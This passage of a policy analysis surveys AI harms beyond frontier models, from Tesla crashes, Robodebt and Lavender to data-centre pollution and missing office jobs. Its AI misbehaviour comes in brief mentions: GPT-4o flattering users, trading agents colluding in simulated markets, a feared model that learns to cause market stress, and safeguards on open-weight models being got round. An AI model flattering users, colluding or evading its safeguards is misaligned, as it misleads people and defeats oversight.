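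US carmakers must report serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) if driver-assistance software was on within 30 seconds of the impact, so crash figures depend less on press reports than figures for wrongful arrests do. In April 2024 NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after reviewing 956 crashes. It identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by the driver appeared to play a part. The count of 13 is a minimum and covers only Tesla crashes up to August 2023. It can't be used to compare Autopilot's safety with that of other systems, because Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company and many other cars don't. It also leaves out any crashes that the software prevented. NHTSA narrowed the reporting rule in June 2025, which makes later totals hard to compare with earlier ones.

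Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and sent them a software update with stronger warnings. NHTSA opened a new inquiry the following April because cars with the update were still crashing. In August 2025 a jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a death in the Florida Keys and ordered it to pay $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In October 2025 NHTSA also began investigating Tesla's more advanced software, which is in about 2.9 million cars, after reports that some had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road.

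### Recommendation systems

A recommendation system predicts which post or video will keep a user watching, shows it, records what the user does and adjusts the next prediction. It can do this without data showing that the user is 13 or unhappy. If a teenager lingers on videos about dieting, the system can show them more, and features such as endless scrolling remove natural stopping points.

Nobody has a credible count of the young people social media has harmed. Many studies link heavy use with poor mental health, but this may be partly because unhappy teenagers spend more time online. The average effect is probably small, though a minority could still suffer serious harm.

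In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had designed their products negligently, and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used them since childhood. Her lawyers challenged the design of the products because US law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The same month, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the public about children's safety. That case was largely about sexual exploitation, so the $375 million can't all be counted as harm from recommendations. The companies said they would appeal both verdicts.

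Regulators have taken action that covers whole populations of users. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its recommendation system, broke EU law on digital services. Since December 2025, Australia has required the main social media platforms to keep out children under 16, which limits children's access to the feed without changing how it works.

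### Rent-setting software

Landlords who use software from the Texas company RealPage give the company private data on their rents, leases and vacancies. The software combines this with data from other landlords nearby and recommends a price for each flat, which many landlords accept. Normally, a landlord who raises the rent risks losing tenants to a cheaper building. If that building's landlord follows recommendations based on the same pool of data, both landlords can charge more without speaking to each other.

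In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that tenants in buildings using rent-setting software paid an average of $70 a month more because of it. The total for 2023 was $3.8 billion, which implies about 4.5 million homes at $840 a year each. Tenants could not detect such an increase from their bills, and the estimate depends on a model of what rents would have been with full competition. RealPage, which sells this kind of software, denies that its product inflates rents.

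The US Justice Department sued RealPage under antitrust law in 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. The settlement would stop RealPage's software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and would allow it to be trained only on data at least a year old. RealPage would pay no fine and admit no wrongdoing. In a separate case brought by tenants, landlords agreed in 2025 to pay more than $141 million, which is less than 4% of the estimated cost to tenants for a single year. In October 2025, New York banned landlords from using rent-setting software of this kind.

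### Robodebt and simple automation

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which relied on simple division, harmed more people than the Dutch and Michigan systems combined. Welfare recipients reported their income every fortnight. From 2015 the government took their annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what they had reported. For example, someone might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then correctly claim benefits with no income for the other half. Their annual income of A$13,000 would average A$500 a fortnight. The scheme would count this as A$500 of undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, and the government would demand repayment unless the person could find old payslips to prove otherwise.

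The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected roughly A$751 million of it. It settled a class action in 2020 and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million in compensation. In 2023, a royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

Whether Robodebt belongs in an account of AI harm depends on the definition. The EU's AI Act excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so it would exclude Robodebt. The AIAAIC database is broader and also covers algorithmic and automated systems. The choice greatly affects the total, since Robodebt alone affected about ten times as many people as the Dutch government has recognised as victims. MiDAS is also a borderline case, because much of what it did was apply fixed rules to mismatched records.

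The argument for including Robodebt is that people experienced it as they would a failure of AI. They received an automated accusation that nobody could explain, and they had to disprove it. Preventing another case would require the same protections whether the software used a neural network or a spreadsheet. The argument for leaving it out is that better AI would not have helped. The formula worked as its designers intended, but it was based on the false assumption that people earn the same amount every fortnight. A critic who cites Robodebt as evidence that AI policy neglects present harm is therefore making a point about public administration.

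The second argument is stronger for a comparison of AI risks, though the first is a good reason to regulate automated decisions as a group. An analyst can accommodate both by reporting one total for systems that infer patterns from data and another that also includes systems that follow fixed rules. It also helps to separate the software's contribution to the harm from other causes. In the Dutch case, the model influenced whom the authority investigated, while the all-or-nothing rule on repayments determined how much families lost. No change to the model could have addressed that rule. *Unprecedented injustice*, the Dutch House of Representatives' parliamentary inquiry report, records that the courts dealt with it in October 2019.

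### Everyday systems built on general-purpose models

The line between everyday systems and frontier models is also becoming less clear. In 2024 Nevada agreed to buy a system from Google that uses generative AI to read transcripts of unemployment appeals and draft decisions for an official to review. If the system misreads a claimant's testimony and the official signs the draft, the result would resemble a MiDAS case, except that a general-purpose model would have made the mistake. An analyst who sorts harms by type of model would put the two cases in different categories, although the claimants would have much the same problem.

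In January 2026 the social network X published code for a feed-ranking system adapted from the design of Grok, xAI's chatbot model. Despite the shared design, the ranking system learns from what users click, like and share. It is still a specialised system because it does only one job, unlike Nevada's, which is a general-purpose model in a specialised role.

As more agencies and companies build on a few large models, a developer's testing could protect many people who never use its own chatbot, which is a reason to pay attention to frontier models. But tests for weapons assistance or loss of control don't show whether a model can read an unemployment file accurately. Accuracy also depends on the agency's records, instructions and deadlines. In Michigan, a far more capable model might have spotted that a claimant had lost a job halfway through the quarter, but it could not have helped people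 who never saw the questionnaire.

### Who had to prove what, and which law helped

All these systems operate on a large scale, so one bad assumption can affect thousands of people before anyone notices a pattern. In benefits, insurance and policing, the system singles out a person, who then has to prove the decision wrong. With cars, social media feeds and rent pricing, there is no decision to appeal, and it is hard to show that the software caused the harm.

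| Case | What the affected person had to show | Main law behind the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch childcare benefits | That they were entitled to the money, without knowing what was missing | Administrative and data protection law, after a parliamentary inquiry |
| MiDAS | That they had not committed fraud, often after the deadline to reply | Constitutional right to due process |
| nH Predict | That they still needed care, while ill | Contract law, with no judgment yet |
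| Face recognition | That they were somewhere else | Constitutional limits on arrest |
| Driver assistance | That the car's design contributed to the crash | Vehicle safety and product liability law |
| Recommendation systems | That the design harmed them | Negligence and consumer protection law |
| Rent-setting software | That rents would otherwise have been lower | Antitrust law |
| Robodebt | What they had earned years earlier | Administrative law and a class action |

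Nearly all of these remedies came from ordinary law. This weakens the claim that harms outside the frontier go unaddressed because policymakers focus on frontier models, since a tenant overcharged by software can rely on the same antitrust law as one overcharged by a cartel. But attention to AI specifically helped bring about the bans on police face recognition and New York's law on rents, and without research into biased algorithms, fewer lawyers might have known what to look for.

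But ordinary law was slow and mostly helped people who could prove their loss. Michigan's claimants waited nearly nine years, and only about a fifth of the people accused qualified for a payment. Courts also act after the damage, when a family may already have lost its home. AI-specific rules could apply earlier. Under the EU's rules for high-risk AI, a provider must test a benefits or policing system before selling it, and the authority using it must assign trained people to oversee it. Michigan had no such overseers. European authorities won't have to assign them until December 2027 at the earliest.

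## Specialised AI systems that could cause mass harm

The software that ruined Dutch and Michigan families harmed tens of thousands of people, one household at a time, but some other systems far from the frontier could harm many people at once. A critic who wants less discussion of frontier models may therefore still want as much discussion of catastrophic risks.

### Dangerous in one domain

Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* explains why a catastrophe may not require general intelligence. AI systems have improved unevenly, beating people at some tasks while trailing them badly at others. Designing a new pathogen takes no skill at law or poetry. If progress stays uneven, some system will probably become superhuman at one dangerous task before any system matches people at everything. The first harm to whole societies would then come from a system that is mediocre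 at most other tasks.

The article mainly warns against waiting for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost everything a human can. A frontier model can fall well short of AGI, as did OpenAI's GPT-4o, whose flattery of users is one of the article's examples. The article therefore shows that AI can be dangerous without being fully general, but other evidence is needed to show that non-frontier models can be dangerous too. Transformer also accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI.

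Narrow systems could also do large-scale damage without a single dramatic event. Surveillance software might let a small group hold on to power with fewer loyal officials, and weapons that favour the attacker might make war between major powers more likely. Both scenarios are speculative, but neither requires an AI with goals of its own.

Defenders of the focus on frontier models can answer that specialised tools require expertise to use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from an industry body that represents the large developers, explains how general models might remove that barrier. Users of advanced biological tools normally have to choose a suitable tool, prepare the data, write some code and interpret the output. A general model can help with every step, so more people could use abilities that already exist. It might also help experts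 do more by combining several tools.

In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents built on seven language models could choose biological tools and begin using them. They recommended testing separately whether agents can design anything with the tools, which is the more worrying ability.

The table sorts the evidence on four kinds of system. Only some of the conjectured harms could plausibly pass a million deaths.

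| Case | Harm that has occurred | Harm shown to be feasible | Conjectured harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological design tools | No publicly known attack | AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria; designs that got past safety screening | A pandemic from an engineered pathogen |
| Military targeting and autonomous weapons | Strikes on people whom software had flagged, in disputed numbers | Drones that finish an attack after losing contact with the operator | Fighting that escalates faster than people can stop it |
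| Automated trading and shared models | Brief crashes and heavy losses at single firms | Trading agents that learn to collude in simulated markets | A financial crisis in which many firms' models sell together |
| Power and other infrastructure | Blackouts involving ordinary software | Remote attacks that cut power, without AI | A long blackout caused by AI that controls the grid |

### Biological design tools

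A biological design tool learns patterns from protein structures or genetic sequences, much as a language model learns them from text. A researcher might ask for a protein that binds to a certain target, and the tool generates a candidate. These tools speed up work on medicines and vaccines, but a few could also help someone make a pathogen more dangerous.

RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, two research organisations, have made the main attempt to rate that danger. They found 1,131 tools, developed in 76 countries, and assessed 57 of the most advanced for maturity, availability and capabilities relevant to misuse. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of the 57 Red (high concern) and 15 Amber (needs a closer look). *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) reports that more than 60% of the Red tools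 are open source, which means that at least eight of them cannot be withdrawn from circulation.

Zakaria presents the index as a way to choose tools for deeper testing, and much of that testing has yet to happen, so a Red rating doesn't mean that anyone has shown the tool can produce a weapon. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* argues that researchers still lack basic measurements of what these models can do, while there is much more work on biological risk from general-purpose AI. In this case, the critics' charge of neglect holds even within research on catastrophic risk.

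Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* finds documented safeguards in only 3.2% of the 1,196 models it covers, nearly all released since September 2024. The share is 95% among the frontier language models in the survey and 1.4% among the rest. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) describes an earlier, smaller survey that put the overall share below 3%, so little seems to have changed.

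The 1.4% figure makes the gap look worse than it is, because most of these models probably need no safeguards. Nearly half of the models in the database are tools for designing proteins and small molecules, many of them for ordinary drug research. The share of Red tools with safeguards would be a more useful figure, but Epoch AI withholds the details for security reasons and doesn't rate how dangerous each model is. Safeguards also vary in strength. Some developers leave dangerous sequences out of the training data, but if they publish the model's parameters, others can restore the missing ability with further training.

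The tools whose training computation Epoch AI could estimate used between 10<sup>17</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so even the largest reached only a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* explains that lawmakers chose computation because it predicts what chatbots can do, but that nobody knows how well it predicts what a biological tool can do. Epoch AI thinks the amount and quality of data limit these tools more than computation does.

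US President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, mainly on biological sequences. This threshold was a thousandth of the order's general one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold would have covered the largest biology models, but not a small one built for a single dangerous purpose.

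It is less certain how close the tools are to enabling a catastrophe. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, found that biological models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Later that year, researchers used AI to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the genomes worked in the laboratory. Microsoft researchers also showed that AI-redesigned proteins could get past the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders, and helped to improve the screening. These results make some steps towards misuse more credible, but designing a virus that infects bacteria falls far short of designing one that spreads between people. By spring 2026, progress in the tools was steady and incremental, according to *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026).

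Practical skill remains a barrier too. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports that, in a mid-2025 trial, language models helped novices in a real laboratory less than many experts had predicted. Novices gain far more from language models on written biology tests, so such tests may overstate the danger. But the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those in the trial.

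### Military targeting and autonomous weapons

Military AI has probably contributed to more deaths than any other type of system in this section, though the number is unknown. Much of the debate concerns Lavender, software the Israeli military used in Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had rated how likely residents were to be militants and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The officers said that a sample check had found about 10% of these identifications were wrong, and that some of the six spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The military denied using AI to identify militants and called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence.

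If the officers' figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. This figure doesn't measure deaths, because the military didn't strike everyone on the list and strikes on real militants also killed people nearby. Officers without the software might have made as many mistakes, but they would have approved fewer targets a day. According to +972's sources, commanders also allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. As with the Dutch rule on repayments, that human decision affected how much damage each error did.

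The UN defines an autonomous weapon as one that identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention, so Lavender was not one. Evidence of autonomous weapons is weaker. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones capable of attacking without a link to an operator, but it did not establish that any had killed someone while operating that way. In Ukraine, both sides have used drones that keep flying towards a target after jamming cuts the operator's signal. A person usually picks the target first, so these weapons are autonomous for only the last part of the attack. The software is small enough to run on a cheap drone.

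States have discussed a treaty on autonomous weapons for more than ten years. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the subject by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). But the main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few can block an agreement. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that this happened in Geneva on November 21, 2026, when the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law was sufficient. The conference gave a group of experts 2027 and 2028 to draft a text, and postponed deciding whether the text will be legally binding.

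The conference's Swiss president called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. JURIST reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to such rules. Diplomats have given this danger a great deal of attention, even though it falls outside the frontier debate, but they have not yet agreed on any binding rules.

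Even a strong treaty might not cover a system like Lavender, because an officer approved each strike. The EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so it would not apply either.

The conjectured harm is much larger. If opposing militaries let machines detect and respond to attacks, a false alarm on one side could set off a real attack by the other before anyone had time to check. Analysts call this a "flash war", after the flash crashes that have already happened in financial markets.

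### Automated trading and shared models

On May 6, 2010, US share prices fell sharply and then largely recovered, all within about half an hour. US regulators later reconstructed the main steps:

1. A mutual fund company set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed for 9% of the trading volume in the previous minute and took no account of price.
2. High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts, then began to sell them rapidly back and forth to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
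3. That trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, although few new buyers had arrived.
4. As prices fell, other firms' systems paused, and many shares had almost no buyers. Some changed hands for a penny.
5. An automatic five-second pause in the futures market gave buyers time to return, and prices recovered.

The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Each program did roughly what its owner intended, and the damage came from their interaction, which no test of a single program would have revealed. Most of the programs followed fixed rules, so the crash, like Robodebt, counts as an AI harm only under a broad definition of AI. Regulators introduced new trading halts afterwards, but in August 2015 the prices of many exchange-traded funds still diverged from the value of their holdings.

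AI could lead many firms to rely on the same few models and react to bad news in the same way. Suppose ten funds each hold 1% of a market and use different methods, and two of them sell on a bad day. Buyers have to absorb 2% of the market. If all ten used the same model, they might all sell, and buyers would have to absorb 10%. The shared model could well be a frontier model, but the danger would then come from how many firms depend on it, not from its most advanced abilities.

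Regulators take this possibility seriously but have little evidence of it so far. In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, listed dependence on a few suppliers and more correlated trading among AI's main risks to the financial system. In a UK survey published that month, three-quarters of financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. The three most common model suppliers accounted for 44% of all the suppliers firms named. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said in April 2025 that a trading model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to cause it.

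Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji have shown that trading agents that learn from experience came to collude in simulated markets without communicating. Nobody has shown that AI has caused a financial crisis. A severe crisis would do great harm through lost jobs and savings, but a threshold of a million deaths is a poor measure of that harm.

### Power grids and other infrastructure

No official body appears to have attributed a major blackout to AI controlling a grid, but ordinary software has contributed to one. In August 2003 a software fault silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so operators didn't realise that power lines were failing, and the blackout spread across an area home to about 50 million people. In December 2015 hackers cut power to roughly 225,000 customers in Ukraine without using AI. Both cases make a large failure involving AI easier to imagine, but they can't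 be used to estimate how likely one is.

The closest recent warning in the United States came from data centres' use of electricity, not from AI controlling anything. In July 2024, after a fault on a power line in northern Virginia, data centres switched to their own backup supply, removing about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within two minutes. Nobody lost power, but the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the grid, reported that operators had to act to bring voltage down.

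Official bodies mostly describe hazards. The US Department of Energy's 2024 assessment named accidental failures of AI, attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and tampering with AI software before it reaches the operator. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, then reviewed the AI risk assessments for each sector of US infrastructure. It found that none had fully measured both how likely a harm was and how much damage it would do. Without those estimates, the agencies can't say whether infrastructure deserves more or less attention than frontier models. Cybersecurity agencies from several countries gave more practical advice in December 2025, warning operators against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial control systems.

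Infrastructure arguably needs less special attention than biology, because engineers already expect equipment to fail, many of them distrust AI, and regulators and backup systems exist. But financial markets also had regulators in 2010, who properly understood the danger only after that year's crash.

### Frontier abilities in smaller models

General-purpose models don't stay at the frontier for long, but their abilities remain available. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as rapidly closing the gap with closed ones. It also notes that developers can't recall these models and that users can get round their built-in safeguards.

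Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In August 2025, it estimated that models small enough to run on a single top-end gaming graphics card matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. Both estimates rest on benchmarks, and some developers train their models to do well on these, so the lag in practical ability may be longer. The lag may also differ for dangerous skills, which general benchmarks don't measure.

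The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V3 in December 2024. V3 used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training computation was 6 × 3.7 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 1.48 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. Outside estimates for OpenAI's original GPT-4, released in March 2023, are around 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. V3 outperformed GPT-4 on many tests with about a sixth of the computation, by these estimates. GPT-4 would be above the EU's threshold for training computation and V3 is below it, although the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

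A policy aimed only at the largest models can therefore give early warning of a dangerous ability, but it can't prevent its spread for long. If a test shows that a frontier model can help a novice do something dangerous, governments may have between a few months and a year before a model that anyone can download does the same. They could use that time to repair software, train officials or restrict dangerous materials. This is a strong reason to test frontier models closely, even for someone who worries more about what people will do with small ones.

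Biological design tools and targeting software give no such warning, because their abilities need not appear in a frontier model first. Controls on the final steps towards harm, such as trading halts, rules on who may approve a strike, and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, work whatever the size of the model. A DNA supplier, for example, can screen an order without knowing which model, if any, designed the sequence. Teran reports that members of both US parties have backed the first serious bill to make DNA screening mandatory.

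## Harms from producing AI and slow changes to society

Some harms from AI have no single output that anyone could block, unlike a dangerous DNA order, which a supplier can refuse. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text prompt to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, about as much as a microwave oven uses in a second. The pollution comes from billions of prompts and from training the models. Likewise, no single chatbot answer keeps a graduate from getting a first job or makes doctors dependent on software.

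It makes more sense to sort these harms by which activity causes them, who controls that activity and how much of it is due to AI than by whether a model is at the frontier. The damage from a data centre's electricity depends on the fuel that power plants burn, the filters they use and who lives downwind, not on the model's capability. Yet frontier developers are behind many of the new data centres, so an analyst who counts only what their models do for users will miss other harm the companies cause.

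### Electricity and air pollution

US data centres used 192 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, 4.7% of the national total, according to *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026). The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory team expects the share to reach 11.8% by 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that data centres' demand grew by 17% worldwide that year. At data centres that focus on AI, it grew by 50%, according to Enlit World. The energy used per AI task fell steeply over the same period, but usage grew faster.

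To estimate the effect on health, researchers calculate how much power plants emit to supply data centres, model where the wind carries it, and work out how much it adds to the fine particles that people breathe. They then use a formula like this one:

extra deaths = population × normal death rate × (1 − e<sup>−β × added particles</sup>)

The value of β comes from long-term health studies. *Health-Informed Computing* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a low value of 0.00639 and a high one of 0.01133. In a city of a million people where 10,000 die in a normal year, an extra 0.05 micrograms of particles per cubic metre of air would cause about three deaths a year with the low value and about six with the high one. That increase is within the range of 0.02 to 0.08 that *Air quality and health impacts of Data Center electricity demand* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes to US data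 centres in 2023. *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) makes a similar estimate for 2025 from data on about 2,800 individual data centres.

| Estimate | Year | Electricity | Deaths a year | Cost of air pollution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 2023 | 176 TWh | 433 (320 to 546) | $6.7 billion |
| Chen and colleagues | 2023 | Grid supply only | 650 (513 from particles, 137 from ozone) | Not estimated |
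| Muller | 2025 | 251 TWh, including cryptocurrency mining | Not reported | $4.6 billion |
| Han and colleagues, projection | 2028 | 325 to 580 TWh | 705 to 1,262 | $11.7 to $20.9 billion |

Muller's estimate of the cost per unit of electricity is about half that of Han and colleagues. One likely reason is that Han and colleagues use emission projections that include regulations only up to May 2018, whereas Muller mostly uses what power plants emitted in 2025. Han and colleagues also count illness, as well as exhaust from backup generators. Chen and colleagues may have found more deaths because they simulated which plants run to meet the extra demand, and these often burn coal. The other two teams assumed that data centres use the region's average power mix.

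Muller's total is much larger, at $24.6 billion, because it adds $20 billion for climate damage. The estimate ranges from about $10 billion to $33 billion, and the low end comes from valuing a ton of carbon dioxide at $50 instead of $190. All these figures cover data centres of every kind. Muller provisionally attributes 15% of the electricity to AI, which makes AI's share of the damage $3.7 billion. If AI raised US output by 0.5%, its share of the damage would equal only 2.4% of the gain, though the people who breathe the exhaust may receive little of that gain.

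The health burden from data centres is modest nationally. By Han and colleagues' figures, it was about 1.3% of the harm from fuel burned in US power plants, factories and buildings in 2023. Masley, in *A crash course on US air pollution*, doesn't expect data centres to become a significant national problem but thinks some are serious local ones. The worst-affected places are often far from any data centre. Several are in West Virginia, where coal plants supply data centres in neighbouring Virginia. The highest health cost per household in any county is about seven times the national average.

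The best-documented case of local harm involves a frontier developer, SpaceXAI. Colossus 2, the data centre where it develops its Grok models, runs on gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, next to the Tennessee state line. In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used satellite measurements to show that nitrogen dioxide near the turbines was about 50% higher from April to July 2026 than at the same hours and dates in the two previous years. No other change among 656 urban locations since 2020 was as unusual. The pollution spread downwind and increased as more turbines arrived.

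About 116,000 people live in the hotspot, 76% of them Black. Roughly two-thirds live in Tennessee, which had no say in approving the turbines. Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, more than 80% of them outside Mississippi. A newer estimate of how deadly fine particles are would raise the figure to 8.5, and neither number includes deaths from ozone or cases of childhood asthma. Nobody could link these estimated deaths to particular people, so an incident database would have no deaths to record. The nearest official nitrogen dioxide monitor that was recently active is 25 kilometres away.

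The turbines were exempt from the usual pollution limits because Mississippi treated them as mobile equipment that would stay for less than a year. Turbines without selective catalytic reduction, a system that removes most nitrogen oxides from the exhaust, produced 78% of the electricity and 98% of the nitrogen oxides. Over 30 years, fitting the system to a new turbine would prevent damage worth about one and a half times the system's cost. Over a single temporary stay, it would cost more than the damage it prevents, so the rule makes a worthwhile control look uneconomic. In Virginia, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Analyzing air pollution health economic risks from AI data centers* puts the damage from another data centre with its own turbines at $53 million to $99 million a year, compared with $49 million at Colossus 2.

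### Water and household bills

Water use is also small nationally but sometimes large locally. Berkeley Lab's 2024 report estimated that US data centres consumed about 17 billion gallons directly in 2023, mostly for cooling, and another 211 billion through the power plants that supplied them. The direct use was far below 0.1% of US water withdrawals. But in The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the municipal supply in 2021. The city went to court to keep that figure secret but later released it.

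A new data centre can raise electricity bills where power is scarce and lower them where it is plentiful. PJM, which runs the grid for about 67 million people in the eastern United States, uses auctions to pay power plants to be available in future. For the year starting in June 2025, these payments cost $14.7 billion, and PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that to existing and expected data centres. This is about $140 per person in the region, although businesses pay part of it. But researchers at Berkeley Lab and the consultancy Brattle found that US states with faster growth in demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises, because more customers shared the fixed cost of the grid.

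### The people who label data

Estimates of labellers' pay depend on whether unpaid time is included. In 2018 Kotaro Hara and colleagues published records from 2,676 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, counting time spent looking for tasks and doing work that clients rejected. The Kenyan labellers who read violent and sexual text for ChatGPT took home a similar amount, although TIME reported that OpenAI's contract paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. Pay now varies widely. Mercor, which hires doctors, lawyers and other specialists to train models, said in 2025 that its average pay was more than $85 an hour.

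The strongest evidence of psychological injury comes from content moderation, a related job. Former Facebook moderators in Kenya, who had also worked for Sama, sued Sama and Meta, and in September 2024 an appeal court ruled that the case against Meta could proceed. A psychiatrist assessed 144 of the moderators and diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all of them, with 81% of cases severe or worse. These were volunteers in a lawsuit, so the share among all moderators is probably lower. Still, Facebook had agreed in 2020 to pay $52 million to moderators in the United States over similar injuries. In January 2025, contractors for Scale AI, which supplies training data to large developers, sued over distress from prompts about suicide and child abuse.

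Moderators and labellers can suffer the same injury from the same material whether their work goes into a frontier model or a simple filter. No reliable count of these workers exists, and few developers report how many they use, so nobody can work out from the individual cases how many have been harmed in total.

### The missing office jobs

The US economy has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict, according to *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo. The researchers extended the 2005 to 2019 employment trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs, and subtracted the actual 31.9 million (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The report concludes that the gap comes mostly from employers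 hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs.

The size of the gap depends on how fast white-collar employment would have grown without AI. If that growth would have been 0.2 percentage points a year slower after 2019, the gap would shrink by about 450,000 jobs. Measuring from April 2023 would enlarge it. Axios' *White-collar jobs are under pressure, but the labor market is fine* (2026) reported that finance, information and business services added 49,000 jobs a month in the decade to April 2023 and then lost 19,000 a month. If the earlier growth had continued, these sectors would have had about 2.5 million more jobs by mid-2026 than they did. But a hiring boom peaked in April 2023, so part of this larger gap reflects the end of the boom.

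According to the report, higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may explain some of the shortfall. Levanon (2026), the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, also points to immigration policy and a working-age population that has stopped growing. But a shortage of workers can't easily explain why office jobs in particular declined, since the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs after April 2023. AI alone can't easily explain the decline either, because it began only five months after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have used ChatGPT to replace workers.

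Comparing similar workers comes closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, but it barely changed in the economy as a whole. However, those industries may also have over-hired the most. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) dealt with much of this problem in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by using payroll records to control for shocks to each firm. If a bank cuts all its junior staff by 10% because of interest rates, and its junior programmers by 26%, only the extra 16 percentage points could be due to AI. They found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and none among experienced workers. The result held when they excluded technology firms, but a firm could still have over-hired programmers more than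 its other staff.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment changed and pay mostly didn't. In *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, Edlich and Slok (2026), who work for the investment firm Apollo, found nearly the opposite. They used records of what people ask Claude to do to identify the occupations with the most AI use. Wages in those occupations grew more slowly after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. Because they compared whole occupations, their averages could hide a fall in employment among beginners. The bank RBC thinks it is too early to blame AI for a lasting break, since productivity growth has not stayed above 3% a year as it did when computers and the internet spread.

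Better evidence would come from companies that introduce AI at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. A large employer could give the software to randomly chosen offices first and compare how many beginners each office hires over the next two years. If the offices with AI hired fewer people for tasks it can handle, AI would be the likely cause. Researchers would also have to check whether new jobs appeared at other firms, because work can move between them. For now, AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but its share of the 1.5 million is unknown. The figure also doesn't mean that 1.5 million people are out of work, since many will have taken other jobs.

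### Information, dependence and power

Researchers have better measurements of the flaws in AI-provided information than of their effects on society. In October 2025, 22 public broadcasters led by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC found at least one significant problem in 45% of chatbots' answers about the news. The study tested older models and didn't measure how many readers believed the errors. The Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in Britain's 2024 general election, but no evidence that they changed the result.

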